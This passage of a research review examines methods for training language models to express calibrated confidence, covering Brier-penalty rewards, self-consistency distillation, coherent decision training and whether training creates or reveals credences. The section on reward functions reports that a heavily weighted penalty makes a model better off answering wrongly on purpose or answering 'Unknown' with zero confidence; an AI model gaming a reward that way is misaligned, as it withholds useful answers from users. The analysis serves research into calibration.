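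Damani and colleagues also had the model write an analysis of its uncertainty before giving a number. When they told the trained model to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. When they asked the model rewarded only for right answers to write the same analysis, its ECE fell from 0.37 to 0.34. The reward therefore mattered much more than the instruction to analyze uncertainty.

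### When the reward makes answers worse

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that the balance between the reward for correctness and the Brier penalty matters. If the penalty has a weight of k, a model that has probability p of being correct and reports p as its confidence earns p − kp(1 − p) on average. With k = 2 and p = 0.4, that is 0.4 − 0.48 = −0.08. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0, so the model does better by answering wrongly on purpose. With k = 2, this is true whenever p is below 0.5.

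The table gives the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model after training with four rewards on questions from HotpotQA, some of which lacked the text needed to answer them.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 0.627 | 0.425 | 0.210 |
| Right answers and Brier penalty, k = 1 | 0.632 | 0.418 | 0.203 |
| Right answers and Brier penalty, k = 2 | 0.530 | 0.232 | 0.096 |
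| Brier penalty only | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

With k = 2, the model lost proportionally more accuracy on harder questions, as the calculation predicts. Tan and colleagues found that a model trained with such a reward could end up answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which is perfectly calibrated but useless to someone who wanted an answer. The bad incentive from k = 2 barely changed accuracy on one set of mathematics problems but reduced it to almost zero on another.

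They also compared rewards that are all highest on average when the model reports its true chance of being right, but that penalise overconfidence and underconfidence differently. Models trained with rewards that penalised overconfidence less generally ended up more overconfident. A proper scoring rule determines which report is best, but training may not reach that report, and the shape of the penalty then affects whether the model ends up overconfident or underconfident.

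Researchers also have to choose whether to set a confidence target for each question or for each response. If a model gets a question right in six of ten attempts, the target could be 0.6 for every attempt, or 1 for the six right attempts and 0 for the rest. A target of 0.6 teaches the model how hard the question is for it, but not which of its attempts went wrong. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) combines the two targets and proves that the best single confidence for a question is still the model's success rate on it. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the confidence a model states during its reasoning as well as its confidence in the final answer.

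### Training on the model's own agreement

In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) trained models without labeling which answers were right. They sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 factual questions and measured how often the other answers were consistent with each one. They then added a hedge that matched the level of agreement, such as "likely" for 55% to 70% or "certain" for above 90%, and trained the models on the hedged answers.

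They grouped answers by sampling agreement and averaged faithfulness over the groups. A model scores about 0.5 if its hedges are unrelated to this agreement. OLMo2 13B, an open model, scored 0.52 before training, 0.58 when they only asked it to express uncertainty, and 0.78 after training. It did almost as well on two sets of questions it hadn't trained on (0.76 and 0.77). Asked who directed *Two of Us*, the trained model replied that it was "unlikely" to have been Bryan Elsley. The wording is odd, but it lets the user know that the model would often have named somebody else.

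The training lowered the model's accuracy by only 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points, and Eikema and colleagues report little change in how often it gave each answer. This matters because a model could also become more faithful by changing its answers to fit its hedges. But the method can't correct a false belief. A model that repeats the same misconception in every sample learns to call it certain, and the model with 90% agreement and 60% accuracy would learn to say "very likely".

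*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) tried something similar with numbers. Cacioli published the plan and the criterion for success before running the main experiment. The model, Gemma 3 4B, almost always stated very high confidence, and its AUROC on trivia questions was only 0.554. Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 questions and set a target confidence based on how many were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. As planned, Cacioli trained the model only on the 1,107 questions for which its most common answer was right.

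The planned experiment failed. The AUROC fell to 0.509 and the model's accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. Cacioli attributes this to the training data, which contained hardly any examples of low confidence. All ten answers were right on 963 of the 1,107 questions, so the model could do well in training by giving "95%" every time.

Cacioli then added the other 893 questions, which was not part of the plan, and the AUROC rose to 0.774. A control run with the targets shuffled among the questions gave an AUROC of 0.501, so the improvement depended on giving the right target for each question. But the model now said either "5%" or "95%" almost every time. It was right 22% of the time when it said "5%" and 77% of the time when it said "95%", which implies an ECE of about 0.18. Its accuracy was again about 7.5 points lower than before training. The result comes from one model and one training run,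 so it needs replication.

The paper describes this as distilling the model's consistency, but the training target was based on the number of right answers, which requires an answer key. The distinction hardly mattered in the planned version, which used only questions whose most common answer was right, so the number of right answers was also the number that agreed with the most common one. The successful version added questions whose most common answer was wrong. If the model gave the same wrong answer ten times, its sampling agreement was 100% but its target was 5%. This version therefore taught the model to judge whether its answers were right, and it provides little evidence about training a model to report its own agreement.

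### Training decisions to fit stated probabilities

Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, used a model's own stated probability as the target and also trained it to act on that probability. In one of their cases, a model reads about a student and estimates the chance that he will drop out. It then has to decide whether to offer him support. Unnecessary support costs 100 and failing to prevent a dropout costs 1,000. If the chance of dropping out is p, offering support costs (1 − p) × 100 on average and doing nothing costs p × 1,000. The two are equal at

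p = 100 ÷ (100 + 1,000) = 0.091

so a model that puts the chance at 30% should offer support, at an expected cost of 70 instead of 300.

The researchers tested six small open models on 200 cases from 20 subject areas. They asked for the probability five times without mentioning a decision, then averaged the replies. In a new conversation, they added the costs and asked for both a probability and a decision. When the models answered without reasoning, a quarter to a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they gave in the same reply. Mentioning the costs also shifted that probability by 0.16 to 0.24, after allowing for random variation, although the evidence about the student hadn't changed.

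Yamin and colleagues then trained each model to repeat its original probability and make the decision that followed from it. The shift fell to between 0.02 and 0.12, even in subject areas the model hadn't trained on. Decisions improved too, but 16% to 43% of decisions still contradicted the stated probability when the researchers described the costs in a form absent from training. Training the models to write out the calculation worked better. Three of the larger models then got fewer than 2% of decisions wrong when the costs were described in a familiar way, though some did worse than before training when the description was unfamiliar.

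This training makes a model coherent without making it accurate. Suppose a student is almost sure to drop out, but the model originally puts the chance at 5%. It learns to keep saying 5% and to withhold support. The stability is useful to an auditor, because a probability that changes with the stakes is poor evidence of what a model believes. But the model always gave its probability and its decision together, so it could calculate the decision from the probability. To find out whether the probability also reflects what guides the model when nobody asks for a probability, researchers would have to request the decision alone and compare it with a probability given in a separate conversation.

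### Revealing a credence or creating one

Gertler objected that asking a person a question can create the belief that person then reports. Training a model to state its confidence raises the same worry on a larger scale. The model may already have had an estimate, which training taught it to put into words. This would fit Miao and Ungar's claim that models have information about their accuracy that their stated confidence doesn't use. Or training may have taught the model a new way of judging answers, so that its reports describe a state it didn't have before.

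Some evidence suggests that training draws on information the model already has. Lin and colleagues found that GPT-3 was almost as well calibrated after seeing 50 examples in its prompt as after training on 10,000. Examples in a prompt don't change a model's weights, so GPT-3 must already have had most of what it needed. Before Cacioli trained Gemma, a probe on its activations could separate right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of up to 0.837, higher than that of the model's reports after training. But training may have taught the model to use clues that only the probe had used before, such as the topic of the question.

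The good results of Damani and colleagues on new sets of questions don't settle this either. Their trained model distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones better than the separate model did for the answers it judged (AUROC 0.68 against 0.58). This advantage may not come from privileged access, because the trained model wrote out an analysis before giving its confidence, the separate model didn't, and the two judged different sets of answers.

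Training can also change the internal signal that the reports are supposed to match. Gani and colleagues compared an ordinary version of Llama 3.1 8B with one that other researchers had trained on long chains of reasoning. On difficult science questions, the reasoning version sounded much less sure (0.46 against 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1), but its internal confidence was slightly higher by both measures they used. They also found that a version of Qwen3-8B trained on the reasoning of a larger model, DeepSeek-R1, sounded more confident than the standard Qwen3-8B but had lower token-based confidence. Its faithfulness on a set of very hard questions was 0.785, compared with 0.546 for the standard version, partly because its measured internal confidence had changed.

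Neither of these models was trained for calibration, and differences in writing style can also affect token probabilities. There is less evidence about calibration training itself. The drop in Gemma's accuracy shows that Cacioli's training changed its answers as well as its reports. But both Cacioli and Damani et al. fitted their probes to models without calibration training, so their results can't show whether the training changes the activations that carry information about correctness.

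A better test would teach a model some facts more thoroughly than others, so that nobody could guess from a question how well the model knew the answer. Researchers could teach it the birthplaces of invented people, some from fifty documents each and others from two. Before any confidence training, they would let the model choose whether to answer each question or pass the question to a teammate, as in Ackerman's game. They would then train it to state its confidence on unrelated topics and ask how confident it was about the invented people's birthplaces. Comparing it with a copy trained on shuffled confidence targets would show whether the content of the confidence training mattered.

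Before training, a model may already be more willing to answer questions about people it has read about often than about people it has read about rarely. If it also states higher confidence about the first group after training, it has learned to report a state that was already guiding its choices. If it states the same confidence about both groups, it has probably learned to judge kinds of question. If neither its choices nor its reports distinguish the groups before training and both do afterwards, training has created at least part of what it reports.

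The researchers could also save the original model's activations for a fixed set of questions and answers and fit a probe to them. After training, they would run the same text through the new model and apply the old probe. If the probe's readings had hardly changed but the model's reports now matched them, that would be evidence that training had improved the reports without changing the underlying state. Changed readings would be harder to interpret, since training might have altered the model's estimate or only how its activations encode it. Steering the new model along the old probe's direction could help separate these possibilities by showing whether that direction still affects what the model reports and whether it answers.
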